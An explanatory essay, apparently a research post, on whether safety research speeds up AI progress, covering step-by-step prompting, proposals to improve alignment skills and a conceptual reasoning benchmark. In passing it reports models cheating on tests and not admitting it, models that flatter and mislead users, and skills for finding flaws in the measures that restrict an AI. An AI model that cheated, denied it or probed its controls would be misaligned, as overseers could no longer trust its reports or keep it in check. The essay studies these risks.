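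Testers also have to be able to recognise cheating. When AISI asked models afterwards about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but either way, AISI doesn't consider asking models a reliable way to detect cheating.

Some safety gains could also shrink as models change, and a table of cheating rates would not show this. If later models did more of their reasoning without writing it down, a method that relies on reading that reasoning might be worth 3 units when researchers invent it and only 1 when powerful AI arrives. A project that sped up AI by making models reason without words would do further harm by weakening safeguards that others had already built.

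### Few researchers, or a few ideas that spread

Christiano has argued that people should generally expect by-products of safety research to be "a small part of total progress". Far more people work on capabilities, and they have more money and stronger reasons to find useful improvements. If an idea is valuable, one of them will probably find it soon.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes this comparison with an efficient market. Markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard to find what others have missed, and few researchers work at the cutting edge of AI. A small group with an unusual view of where AI is heading could therefore discover something important well before anyone else. Steiner made a similar point to defend small safety teams, and it applies equally to the side effects of their work.

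Step-by-step prompting is the best example of a simple idea spreading. Researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a question made language models much better at reasoning. At first this was only a way to get more out of existing models, but it worked on many kinds of problem, was very easy to copy, and encouraged developers to train models to reason at length. Judging it by its effect on one arithmetic test would have badly underestimated its effect on the field.

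The example shows how far one idea can spread, but not how often safety research produces such ideas, because this one came mostly from mainstream machine-learning research. It may also be unusual. One participant in the 2026 debate over alignment skills says that capabilities researchers typically find that training on one kind of task doesn't carry over very far unless it is done on an enormous scale, and that they regard longer reasoning and instruction-following as exceptions.

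Both sides could be right if most projects have almost no effect and a few have a very large one. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 safety projects don't affect the pace of AI and the other one speeds it up by ten weeks. The average speedup is less than two hours per project. A reviewer who looked at typical projects would find nothing to worry about, and a strict rule for all 1,000 would slow 999 harmless projects to catch one harmful one.

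It makes more sense to look for the features that helped step-by-step prompting spread: it works on many tasks, needs little computing power and can be described briefly. Methods with these features deserve careful thought before their inventors share them, while those that work only on one model or for a narrow safety problem usually don't.

### Improving the skills that alignment research needs

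Some safety researchers now want to deliberately improve AI skills that they think would help safety more than they would speed up AI. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have suggested making AI systems better at alignment research, while acknowledging the trade-off with capabilities. People could then hand the research over while the systems are still relatively weak and therefore safer to rely on. Wei Dai has proposed improving AI's strategic competence so that it can help people arrange a pause in AI development, but warns that this could also make things worse.

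Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe a way to measure one of these skills. Conceptual reasoning, as they use the term, means thinking about questions where there is little evidence and no practical way to check the answer, as in much of philosophy. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Anthropic. Their index combines three tests:

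- Models rate 1,461 arguments against short statements of a position, and the test compares their ratings with those of experts. This counts for 60% of the score.
- Models answer related questions, and the test checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, they shouldn't think that "A and B" is more likely than A alone. This counts for 20%.
- Models answer 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how to act when dealing with a near copy of oneself. This also counts for 20%.

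Because experts disagree, even an excellent judge would score only about 85 on the first test. The highest realistic total is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6. One researcher supplied at least one rating for nearly every argument, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with that person's judgement.

The results give some support to each side of the dispute. Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on this one, so the skill isn't just general ability. But the best scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling of the first test in about a year. If ordinary progress continues at that rate, work aimed specifically at such tests can't bring the improvement forward by much more than a year.

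In a public exchange in 2026, a critic of this strategy argued that many of the same weaknesses in current models hold back both alignment and capabilities research. The models handle messy questions badly and become unreliable where nobody can check the answer. Fixing these weaknesses would help them think about alignment, but it would also help them choose promising experiments and design new networks. It would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as getting a law passed or negotiating a pause.

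The critic also doubted that a lack of skill is what stops people from handing alignment research over to AI systems. People must be able to trust the systems that do it, and current models still flatter and mislead users. Skill at this research will probably improve anyway as models become more capable, so the critic would rather work on trust.

A researcher who had worked on a decision-theory dataset replied that today's models are already aligned enough to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, helps with alignment experiments much more than Opus 4.1 did. This answer is reasonable for experiments whose results people can check, but less convincing for the philosophical work at issue, where a subtly dishonest argument would be hard to detect.

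### Whether the work can be both tractable and harmless

The sharpest disagreement was over two claims that supporters of this work seem to need. The first is that a small group can improve these skills substantially. The second, which they make when asked about side effects, is that a small group can hardly advance AI, because companies are spending billions and have already made the easy improvements. The critic argued that these claims conflict if the skills overlap with those used in capabilities research. If easy improvements remain, finding them could speed up AI, and if none remain, the safety work will probably fail too.

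The researcher replied that companies concentrate on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and neglect some skills that would be easy to improve. The researcher compared philosophy to Ainu, a language with very few speakers. One of those speakers could greatly improve a model's Ainu, and the model could then debate ethics in Ainu. But it wouldn't be much better at debating ethics in general, even though companies are working hard on general reasoning.

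This shows that the claims can be consistent, which the critic had doubted. But philosophy may not be much like Ainu, because learning a language lets a model express abilities it already has, whereas learning to judge difficult arguments might improve its judgement in many fields. The case for separation is strongest for moral philosophy, because deciding what is valuable doesn't require better predictions about the world. It is weaker for general reasoning about uncertain questions, since researchers use that whenever they choose what to try next. Another participant thought even this overlap was small, because much AI progress depends on narrow engineering skills, and a model as good as a human philosopher seems unlikely to invent an advance like the attention mechanism.

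Some people want to reduce "slop", or plausible but worthless AI output, so that AI systems don't produce convincing but useless safety research. A commenter on *Anti-slop interventions* replied that an AI system that produces slop is more or less one that doesn't work very well. Reducing slop in general would then be ordinary capabilities research. To be a good safety project, the work would have to target errors that matter for safety and that companies would otherwise ignore.

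The effect on capabilities also depends on the form of the work. The researcher conceded that new training techniques tend to be useful in many fields, and therefore preferred to collect data, such as recordings of philosophers' discussions and better test questions, and to adapt existing training methods to philosophy. A recording about ethics would do little to improve a model's programming, but a new way of training on questions without clear answers could improve it a lot. Ngo thinks a project to automate alignment research a few years ago might well have invented reasoning models.

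Neglect makes philosophy an attractive target, but it also makes some other skills especially risky to improve. The same researcher worried most about skills that could help an AI system take control and that companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the measures that restrict it. If few other people are improving a dangerous skill, a safety project that improves it by accident could make a large difference.

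WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* proposes measuring desirable forms of reasoning alongside harmful ones, for example by checking whether models that become more consistent also become better at deception. Researchers could do this well with a paired comparison, training one copy of a model on philosophical arguments and another on the same amount of ordinary text, then testing both on conceptual reasoning, AI research, deception, and finding flaws in safety measures.

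If conceptual reasoning alone improved, the Ainu comparison would look sound. If skill at AI research also improved, a funder would need to know by how much, and whether the extra alignment work was worth the lost time. The trial should use a large model, because a small one could understate the side effects. The researchers should also decide in advance what to do if the dangerous skills improve, because they will then have a working method for improving them.
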